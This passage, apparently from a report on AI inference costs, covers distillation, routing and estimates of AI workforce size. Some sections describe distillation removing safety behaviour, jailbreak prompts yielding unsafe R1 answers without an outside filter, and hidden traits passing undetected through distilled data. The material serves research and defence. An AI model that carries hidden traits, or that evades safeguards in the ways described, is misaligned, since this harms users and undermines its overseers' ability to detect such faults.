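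None of these corrections brings AI close to the price of a person on the tasks the post covered. The post's age is a bigger limitation. Time horizons were around 12 hours when it appeared and are now about a working week, so it cannot show the ratio of AI cost to human wages at the current frontier. AISI's rough token counts for cybersecurity are millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At $1.45 per million, one million tokens cost about 1% of an engineer's hourly wage, but a billion cost $1,450, or 30% of the engineer's $4,800 wage for a 40-hour week. These counts are only orders of magnitude, but they give some reason to think the ratio could rise on very long tasks.

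### From the cost ratio to the cost of a success

An employer also pays for failed attempts and for finding out which ones failed. If someone checks every attempt, the formula is:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

An engineer would charge $240 for a two-hour task at the model's 50% horizon. Each attempt by the model costs 3% of that, or $7.20. The table assumes that checks are accurate and that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt.

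| Method of checking | Cost per check | Cost per success | Share of the engineer's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | about $0 | $14.40 | 6% |
| Engineer, 10 minutes | $20 | $54.40 | 23% |
| Engineer, 30 minutes | $60 | $134.40 | 56% |

A budget of $1,000 an hour would pay for eight engineers or, at $3.60 per worker-hour, about 280 AI workers. Accounting for failures lowers the number of AI workers to about 140, and adding a ten-minute check of every attempt lowers it to 37.

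Automatic tests are cheap but can pass poor work. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the same were true here, only a quarter of attempts would be good enough. The company could run the tests first and have an engineer spend ten minutes reviewing each change that passed. Each accepted change would then take four attempts and two reviews on average and cost $68.80, or 29% of the engineer's price. With the reviewer's feedback, the agent might be able to repair a rejected change for less than the cost of a new attempt.

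A company can also try the agent once and give any failure to an engineer. This saves money whenever:

success rate > (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ cost of the person

With a ten-minute check, the right side is $27.20 ÷ $240, or about 11%. An agent that succeeds only one time in five would still be worth one try, provided its failures do no damage. If Ord's figure for GPT-5 were right, a single attempt would cost as much as the engineer, and no success rate would justify it.

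Redwood Research argues that companies can cap their spending, retry the failures and still profit. The number of retries that makes sense depends on why the attempts fail. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a company has 120 two-hour tasks that split the same way, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. Each attempt costs $27.20, including the cost of checking it.

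| Round | Attempts | New successes | Cost per new success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | $54 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | $163 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | $272 |

The third round costs more per success than the engineer's $240, so the company should stop after two and give the remaining 50 tasks to engineers. The whole job then costs $16,896, compared with $28,800 if engineers did everything. The company saves 41%, although the agent's inference for each attempt costs only 3% of the engineer's price.

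## Making a capable model cheaper to run

The cost ratio falls when developers make the same capability cheaper to run. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), store the parameters at lower precision, use fewer parameters for each token, or reserve the expensive model for the tasks that need it. Distillation needs the most care because the small model can differ from the original in ways that benchmarks miss.

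### How a cheap model learns from an expensive one

In distillation, a developer runs an expensive "teacher" model on a large body of text or problems, records its output, and adjusts the parameters of a cheaper "student" model until the student produces similar output. The developer can then run the student without the teacher.

One version uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". In ordinary training, the student learns only that the next word was "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 1%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. For each token, training reduces this quantity:

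loss = − sum of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary training uses the same formula but replaces the teacher's probabilities with 100% for the token that came next and 0% for all the others.

In another version, the teacher writes out step-by-step solutions to problems, the developer discards the wrong ones, and the student trains on the rest as ordinary text. A company can do this even if it can reach the teacher only through a paid service. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for this method, but the name is common.

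A student model can learn things from a teacher model that it would be very unlikely to find by itself. In reinforcement learning, a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. If a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a developer who pays for a thousand attempts will almost certainly see no success. A teacher's 5,000-token solution gives the student 5,000 tokens to predict, including the step it would have missed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that small models can carry out reasoning strategies they are unable to discover.

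### The DeepSeek-R1 experiments

DeepSeek tested this in January 2025 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It trained six smaller open-weight models on 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1. It also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for one of the six, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
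|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

On every test, the distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning, and on AIME it led by 26 points. Even the distilled 7B model beat the larger reinforcement-learning model on both mathematics tests, though not on science or programming.

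The 32B student saves less computation than its size suggests. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the student needs 86% as much arithmetic. The saving is mostly in memory. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 GB, while the student's take up 32 GB and fit on one data-centre chip. The 7B model needs about a fifth of R1's arithmetic but scores 24 points lower on AIME.

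*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared how many problems models could solve when given many attempts. It concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time could not make a model solve problems beyond its base model's reach, whereas the distilled 7B model did solve such problems. A DeepSeek result points the other way. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7B mathematics model released before any reasoning model existed, so the model could not have picked up such reasoning from its training data. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME problems, against 7.9% for the standard version. But those scores are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the base model would have solved the same problems in a few hundred tries.

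The comparison also leaves out the cost of first training R1, the teacher model. DeepSeek expected further advances to need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's output probabilities. They used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. Ordinary training always caught up when given enough data and computation.

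The costs explain the condition about the teacher. Suppose a developer trains a student with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using a teacher with 30 billion parameters that it trained on 600 billion tokens. The rules of two FLOP per parameter for running a model and six for training it give:

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher on the student's data | 6 × 10²² |
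| Training the teacher | 10.8 × 10²² |

When a developer trains a single student, the teacher accounts for about 90% of the computation. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and uses them for ten students, the teacher adds 1.7 × 10²² per student, roughly as much as training the student itself. A company that already sells its frontier model has already paid for the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues found that making the teacher better improved the student up to a point, then made it worse because the teacher's output became too hard for the student to imitate. A developer may therefore do better with a mid-sized teacher than with its best model.

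Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad ability several-fold, and much more for a narrow skill such as school mathematics. Epoch would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher model kept all of the teacher's abilities. The training data can be cheap, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1.

### Amplifying a model and then distilling it

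The teacher can also be the same model with more time to think. A developer first uses long reasoning or search to make the model more capable, which also makes it more expensive to run. The developer then trains a new version to give the same answers directly, and repeats the process with that version.

Ord's essay for Forethought explains the loop with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo:

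1. The starting model looks at a Go position and estimates which moves a skilled player would choose and who will win. It does this in one pass, without looking ahead.
2. Two copies play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program follows possible moves and replies, calling the model thousands of times. The model plus search plays much better than the model alone.
3. Training adjusts the model so that its first guess at a move is closer to the choice the search made, and its estimate of the winner is closer to the actual result.
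4. The improved model is a little weaker than the old model with search, but far cheaper per move. It goes back to step 2, where the search now starts from better guesses.

The same loop can make a model cheaper to run by training it on solutions it found through long reasoning. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems in a short attempt costing $0.05, and 70% with long reasoning costing $5. The developer spends $5 million running long reasoning on a million problems, then trains the model on the correct solutions. If the new version solves 60% of problems for $0.05 each, ten million tasks cost $500,000 instead of the $50 million they would cost with long reasoning. The success rate is 10 percentage points lower, but the same chips can handle a hundred times as many tasks.

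R1 is already a strong reasoning model, but taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, at 64 times the cost. A developer could distil some of this gain into the next version by training it on the solutions that reached the majority answer.

Go suits the loop because the rules decide who won. Mathematics and programming have similar checks. For essays, Ord suggests several rounds of editing, then keeping only the best essays. That requires an accurate judge, because training would build the judge's errors into the model.

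### How soon cheaper models catch up

Buyers can measure how long a cheaper model takes to arrive, and how much less it costs, without knowing how the developer cut the cost. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page, updated on 26 November 2026, gives Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at $6.95 per task. Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14, a fiftieth of the cost. Part of that gap reflects Ember's lower ability, so Muse Spark 1.3 is a closer comparison. It has been available since about September and scores 37 at $2.39. Within Meta's range, the cost of roughly that score fell 17-fold in about two months.

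The summer of 2026 offers a comparison at exactly equal scores. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, and by July three cheaper models had matched its score of 51 on the version of the index then in use. The costs come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*, and the delay for GLM-5.2 from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

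| Model | Months after GPT-5.4 | Cost per task | Share of GPT-5.4's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | $0.89 | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 3.4 | $0.37 | 42% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 4 | $0.26 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | $0.21 | 24% |

OpenAI's later 80% price cut would bring Luna to about $0.04, a twentieth of GPT-5.4's cost, if it still uses as many tokens.

The discount is smaller near the frontier. In early September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, then less than two months old, scored 61 at $0.95, so choosing GLM-5.3 saved 28% for a score one point lower.

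Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months across many benchmarks since January 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

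Public benchmarks probably make the delay between closed and open models look too short. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, measured how long open models took to match the scores closed models had reached on 17 benchmarks. The delay was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on very similar ones. Some of the difference could also arise because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose errors can lower the scores.

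The delay also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which open models close most of the gap with closed models, then a new kind of closed model opens another. Meta's Llama 2 had a composite score of 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. Four months is a reasonable starting point for a general estimate, but eight to ten months is safer for work unlike the public tests.

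### What the cheaper model may lose

Smaller models lose some abilities faster than others. The 1.5B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but less than half as high on GPQA Diamond, where guessing alone gives 25%. A small model can learn a method of solving equations, but it can store fewer facts. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. A company that chose a cheap model for its mathematics score could find that the model answers questions about tax law poorly.

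Distillation can also remove safety behaviour. *DART* (2026) trained a student to judge when differences between demographic groups matter to a question. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that had kept the teacher's answers safe. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) found a similar loss in a small test of medical models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that even distilling on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests.

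One likely reason is that examples of solved problems contain few refusals, so a student that trains on 800,000 helpful answers gets almost no practice in declining. Developers can add that practice. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, and passed on its safety features without making the student refuse harmless requests too. After further training to repair the damage, DART's final model was more accurate and less toxic than the model it started from.

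Some safeguards sit outside the model, so distillation cannot copy them. DeepSeek's own service checks R1's answers with a separate risk control system. When testers used prompts designed to get around R1's training, 85.9% of its answers were unsafe without this system and 4.3% were unsafe with it. Anyone who runs a model distilled from R1 must supply their own filter.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

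Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and filtered the lists. They then trained a student, which started as the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of them. Although the data contained only numbers, many of the students trained this way named the teacher's animal as their favourite more often than a control student did.

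The effect was stronger for politicians. One student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, the Qwen students named the animal less often than the control did. Chess moves carried the traits more weakly than numbers did, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

Inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal such a trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell one teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that hidden traits showed up more clearly in students trained on more data. Students may also acquire traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026),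 so a test for the original trait alone could miss some of the change.

The risk depends on how closely the two models are related. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. A small student usually has a different base model from its large teacher, which should offer some protection. The amplify-and-distil loop has less protection because each version learns from a slower version of itself. A hidden fault in an early version could therefore pass through every later round.

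*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does not require knowing the trait in advance. It involves training students on different sets of the teacher's data and looking for the parameter change that all the students share. Developers can strengthen that change to see what the trait is, or remove the change to suppress the trait. In tests with animal preferences, removal suppressed the trait and barely reduced performance, but a preference for owls is a much simpler target than a tendency to deceive.

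### Lower precision and sparse models

Developers can also save memory by storing each parameter with fewer digits. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters in a 167 GB file, according to Willison (2026), or about 0.55 bytes per parameter. At the older standard of two bytes, it would take 608 GB. When few users share the chips, decode speed depends on how fast the chips can read the weights, so the smaller file can let the model generate tokens more than three times as fast. But rounding the parameters too far makes the model less accurate.

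Sparse models, such as the mixture-of-experts designs described earlier, save arithmetic instead, but the chips still have to hold all the parameters.

### Sending easy tasks to cheap models

Routing chooses between models for each task without changing the models themselves. A router, which can be a small model or a set of rules, estimates how hard a task is, then sends easy tasks to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one.

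In July, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* put Sol's cost at $1.04 per task on the Intelligence Index and Luna's at 80% less, or $0.21. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, and Luna can do 700 of them as well as Sol can. The company can use a router to choose a model for each task, or it can try Luna on everything and pass the failures to Sol.

| Method | Tasks run on Luna | Tasks run on Sol | Total cost |
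|---|---|---|---|
| Sol for everything | 0 | 1,000 | $1,040 |
| Perfect router | 700 | 300 | $459 |
| Luna first, then Sol | 1,000 | 300 | $522 |

Trying Luna first costs only $63 more than a perfect router, and the company does not have to predict which tasks are hard. It must still recognise failures, which the table assumes it can do for free. On that assumption, trying Luna first saves money if Luna succeeds on more than 20% of tasks ($0.21 ÷ $1.04), by the same rule as for trying an agent before an engineer. Switching from Luna to Sol in the middle of a long task costs more, because Sol cannot use Luna's KV cache and has to process the whole text again.

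The perfect router saves $581 per 1,000 tasks, but real routers send some tasks to the wrong model. At PitchBook's figure of $17 per failure, sending 35 hard tasks to Luna by mistake would cancel that saving if Luna failed on all of them. When failures are costly, a router should therefore send doubtful cases to the expensive model.

Luna's later price cut, to about $0.04 per task, lowers the perfect router's bill from $459 to $341. Sol's 300 tasks account for $312 of that, so making Luna free would save only another $29. A better Luna that could take over 100 of Sol's tasks would save $100.

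## Estimating the size of an AI workforce

When models need less computation to run, the same chips can support more AI workers. Published estimates of the number of workers range from a few thousand to several billion, because they cover different chips and years and are based on very different amounts of computation per worker.

### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

Epoch AI reached its October 2025 figure of 7 million workers in five steps.

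1. It used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. The 90% interval was 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of this, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, did inference.
2. It converted the chips into FLOP. An H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 480,000 of them could do 8.2 × 10²⁵ in a day. Epoch AI assumed that real chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed, and settled on about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 12%.
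3. It divided by the 100 to 600 billion FLOP that GPT-5 probably needs for each token, which gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
4. It checked this against usage. ChatGPT's users were probably sending 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for customers who use the models through their own software, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.
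5. It divided by the tokens in one person's working day, using the two measures described earlier.

| Measure of a working day | Tokens per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A person's thinking, at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 79 million |
| GPT-5 on timed software tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on timed software tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI kept the first measure because software tasks may not be typical. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think it through. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range for software tasks, so it seems to depend mostly on the software measure.

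Later evidence supports the chip count. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Steady growth between those dates would put the total at about 1.2 million in late September 2025, close to the 1.1 million in the original estimate. Most of the uncertainty therefore lies in the steps after the chip count.

The 19 trillion tokens were roughly what OpenAI's models were already producing for its users, so the company could have moved the 7 million workers to other tasks only by serving those users less.

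### Dividing by the brain's computation

An older method divides the available computation by an estimate of the computation a human brain performs. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. Carlsmith added that such software might be very hard to create.

OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, enough for about 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times larger.

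Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the two methods treat hours differently. The brain method counts workers running at any moment, while Epoch AI's method divides 24 hours' worth of tokens by the number a person processes in eight hours. If each worker is counted as working an eight-hour day, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

The rest of the gap comes from how little arithmetic a language model needs for each token. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours thinks about eight tokens per second. At that speed, GPT-5 would need between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP per second, hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. The token method is better for existing models because it uses the computation they need. The brain figure is useful mainly for guessing about future systems whose design nobody knows.

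### Counting from the training run

Several other estimates start with the chips that trained a model, since the developer can use them to run it once training ends. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for GPT-4. Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Davidson assumed that GPT-4 needs 10¹² FLOP for each token, so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies running at ten tokens a second each. He expected about ten times as many copies with each new generation, or 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

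It may seem odd that a larger model, which costs more to run, should come in more copies. Lukas Finnveden explains why in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Each token costs about three times as much in training as in inference. The chips that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore run it on 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days:

tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ seconds of training

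The number of copies doesn't depend directly on the model's size, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute per token both to train and to run. It depends on how much text the developer trained the model on and how quickly. Under the Chinchilla recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters also trains on ten times the text. The table assumes 100 days of training.

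| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Tokens per second afterwards | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 million | 140,000 |

The second model needs 100 times as many chips as the first to train in the same time, but each copy needs only ten times as many to run, so the chips used for training can run ten times as many copies.

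Finnveden also estimated a rough minimum for the number of copies the world could run. A quarter of the world's AI chips at the time could do 10²¹ FLOP per second. In a year, they could train a model with 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second with that model, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Developers now train on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla recommends, which raises the number of copies, but memory limits reduce it by making chips much less efficient at generating text than at training.

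Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could then run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which Karnofsky describes as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same compute would run about 30 million copies for a year.

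Karnofsky's figure measures an amount of work, so the number of copies the developer could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once.

### Five methods, one future model

The 2024 LessWrong post about counting AGIs used five methods. The table applies four of them to a model trained in 2030 with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The first, second and fourth assume that a person produces ten words, or 13.3 tokens, a second.

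| Method | Assumption about running costs | Number of AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Cost per token rises in proportion to training computation, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| Flat cost | A token costs the same as with GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | Each AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 22 million |
| Chips | The model is 100 times the size of GPT-4 and runs on 102 million H100-equivalents | 20 million |

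The fifth method adjusts the other four for an AI that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. The post covers models that need 10 to 10,000 times as many, which would cut their estimates by the same factor.

The first two results differ by a factor of nearly 800,000, though they describe the same training run and the same kind of worker. Both rest on extreme assumptions about how the computation needed per token changes. Under the Chinchilla recipe, it rises with the square root of training computation. The 2030 model would have about 9,000 times GPT-4's training computation, so each token would take 95 times as much computation, and the result that assumes no change per token would fall from 6.1 billion to about 64 million. That is within a factor of about three of the results from the brain and chip methods, though all of these estimates assume that a model's token is worth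 as much as a person's.

### Counting from prices

Milkweed's *Compute as People* starts its estimate with the prices companies charge for tokens. On software tasks that models could complete, about $80 of tokens did work that took people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Milkweed estimated that this was half the hourly cost of renting an H100 from Amazon, which implies that one H100 could do the work of two people. The world's 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could therefore have supplied 8 million workers at any moment.

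By the same rule, OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips could run 960,000 workers at a time, or 2.9 million working eight-hour days. That is well within Epoch AI's range. But this estimate depends on a rental price of about $12 an hour, and large buyers pay much less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, $6 rents about three hours of an H100 instead of half an hour, and the world total drops from 8 million workers to 1.3 million. The $6 includes the seller's margin, so the chip time probably costs less than $6 and the true number is probably higher than 1.3 million.

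Milkweed then assumed that inference costs would keep falling at least tenfold a year, in which case the available chips could match 1% of the world's knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. Costs can fall that fast for a fixed level of ability, but Zhu found that the price buyers paid for a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The projection therefore fits a workforce that stays at an older level of ability better than one that always uses the newest models.

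### Why output can grow faster than the number of chips

The train-once-deploy-many argument concerns the whole workforce's output. In Epoch AI's formula, output ∝ I × Tᶜ, I is inference computation and T is training computation. Epoch AI derives the formula from two assumptions: that doubling inference computation with the same model doubles output, and that a developer can always make up for a tenfold cut in training computation by using 10ᶜ times as much inference computation.

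When c equals 1, doubling both training and inference quadruples output, so two identical companies that merged and trained one model together would produce twice their previous combined output.

The result does not depend on c being exactly 1. Ord's rule of thumb for exchanging training and inference implies a c of about 1.4, so doubling both would multiply output by 5.3. With a c of 0.5, doubling both would still multiply output by 2.8.

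The assumption about inference is harder to defend. Doubling the number of copies doubles the useful work only if there are twice as many tasks worth doing. A company that answers all its customers' questions with 1,000 AI workers gains little from another 1,000. Researchers could find uses for more of the extra workers, but some of those workers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

The tradeoff between training and inference also has limits. Epoch AI accepts that beyond some point, more training stops helping with a given task. Otherwise, generating a token would eventually take less than one FLOP, which is impossible. Before then, the AI workforce can still grow faster than the supply of chips for several doublings if the developer increases training and inference together.

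Under the Chinchilla recipe, doubling the training computation makes the model about 1.4 times larger. Twice as many inference chips can then run only about 1.4 times as many copies. For total output to quadruple, each copy has to do about 2.8 times as much work, so counting only the copies would miss most of the gain.

If AI workers could also make chips, growth would speed up. In a simple model by Epoch AI, with c equal to 1, the growth rate doubles each time the stock of chips and the training computation both double. But the model assumes that chips never wear out and that the economy puts all its output into making more of them, so it is a better guide to whether growth would speed up than to how fast.

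### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how much the number of workers changes between low and high values of each input. The context figures come from the earlier calculation for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the others come mostly from Epoch AI's count for OpenAI.

| Input | Values compared | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | 8,000 or 128,000 input tokens | up to 40 times |
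| Tokens for a day's work | 240,000 or 8 million | 33 times |
| Computation per token | 100 or 600 billion FLOP | 6 times |
| Chip utilisation | 5% or 30% of rated speed | 6 times |
| Hours worked | Nonstop or 40 hours a week | 4.2 times |
| OpenAI's chips | 800,000 or 1.4 million | 1.8 times |

These factors overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the uncertainty. For example, long contexts can lower utilisation because the chips spend more time waiting for memory. A smaller model needs less computation per token but may use more tokens to finish a task.

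The table omits the speed of each agent because, except at high speeds, speed changes the number of agents but hardly affects the number of workers.

For most estimators, the number of tokens needed for a day's work is the best input to improve, because they can measure it. Suppose a company's chips produce 1 billion tokens a day. The values in the table would give it between 125 and 4,200 workers. The company then tries its agent on work that its staff have timed, and finds that each attempt at a day's work uses 2 million tokens and half the attempts fail. Each finished day of work therefore takes 4 million tokens on average, so the company has 250 workers.

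### An illustrative count for late 2026

Nobody outside OpenAI has all the figures to repeat the estimate for late 2026, so this calculation is only an illustration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple over the year. Tripling the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 gives about 5.2 million. About half of OpenAI's spending on computation in 2025 went to research and development, so the calculation allots half of the 2026 capacity to inference.

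| | October 2025 | Late 2026 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in total | 1.1 million | 5.2 million |
| Share used for inference | 44% | 50% |
| H100-equivalents for inference | 480,000 | 2.6 million |
| FLOP per day, at 12% of rated speed | 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Workers, at 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million | 13 to 130 million |

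The middle of the new range is about 40 million workers. The calculation holds the computation per token and the tokens per task at their 2025 values, so it applies to workers like GPT-5 doing tasks of about an hour. Newer chips also handle agents' long contexts better than expected from their FLOP. If OpenAI gained as much from this as Li found for the world as a whole, the number could be up to 1.8 times higher.

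There would be far fewer workers on week-long projects. AISI roughly estimated that a week of cybersecurity work takes billions of tokens. Even at 1 billion tokens for a five-day week, each worker would need 200 million a day, so 100 trillion tokens a day would supply only 500,000 workers. The number of workers could be higher, because caching saves computation on text that an agent rereads. The same chips could amount to tens of millions of workers on short tasks and perhaps a million or so on long ones.

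OpenAI's chips are only part of the world's supply. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, roughly nine times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Most of the world's AI computation probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. A count of AI workers based on all the world's chips therefore assumes that the chips' owners would stop using them for other things, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

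Cheaper models raise the number further. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026, Elliot Stewart reports that Epoch AI's newest estimate of how many agents could soon exist worldwide has an upper bound of nearly 2 billion if the agents run on cheap models. That figure counts running agents, regardless of how much work each one does.

### Errors to look for

Anyone checking a published count can start with these errors:

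- Slips in the arithmetic. Finnveden's post prints 1.6 × 10¹³ parameters in a line where the answer requires 1.1 × 10¹³. The formula for the LessWrong post's fifth method would give more AGIs when each token is worth less, although its table makes the adjustment in the right direction.
- Different hours for AI and people. Milkweed compares 8 million AI workers running nonstop with 1 billion people who do knowledge work. If those people work 40 hours a week, the AI workers match about 34 million of them, or 3% instead of 1%.
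- Different kinds of token. In one set of machine-learning research tasks, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 500,000 in each eight-hour run. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the output alone gives 38 million runs a day, but dividing by all the tokens gives 640,000. If the 19 trillion includes input, the tokens per run must include it too.
- Failed attempts left out, which makes the number of workers too high.
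- Speed counted twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying the copies by their speed is valid only if the chips can run all of them that fast at once. An estimate that divided total tokens by a person's speed has already counted it.
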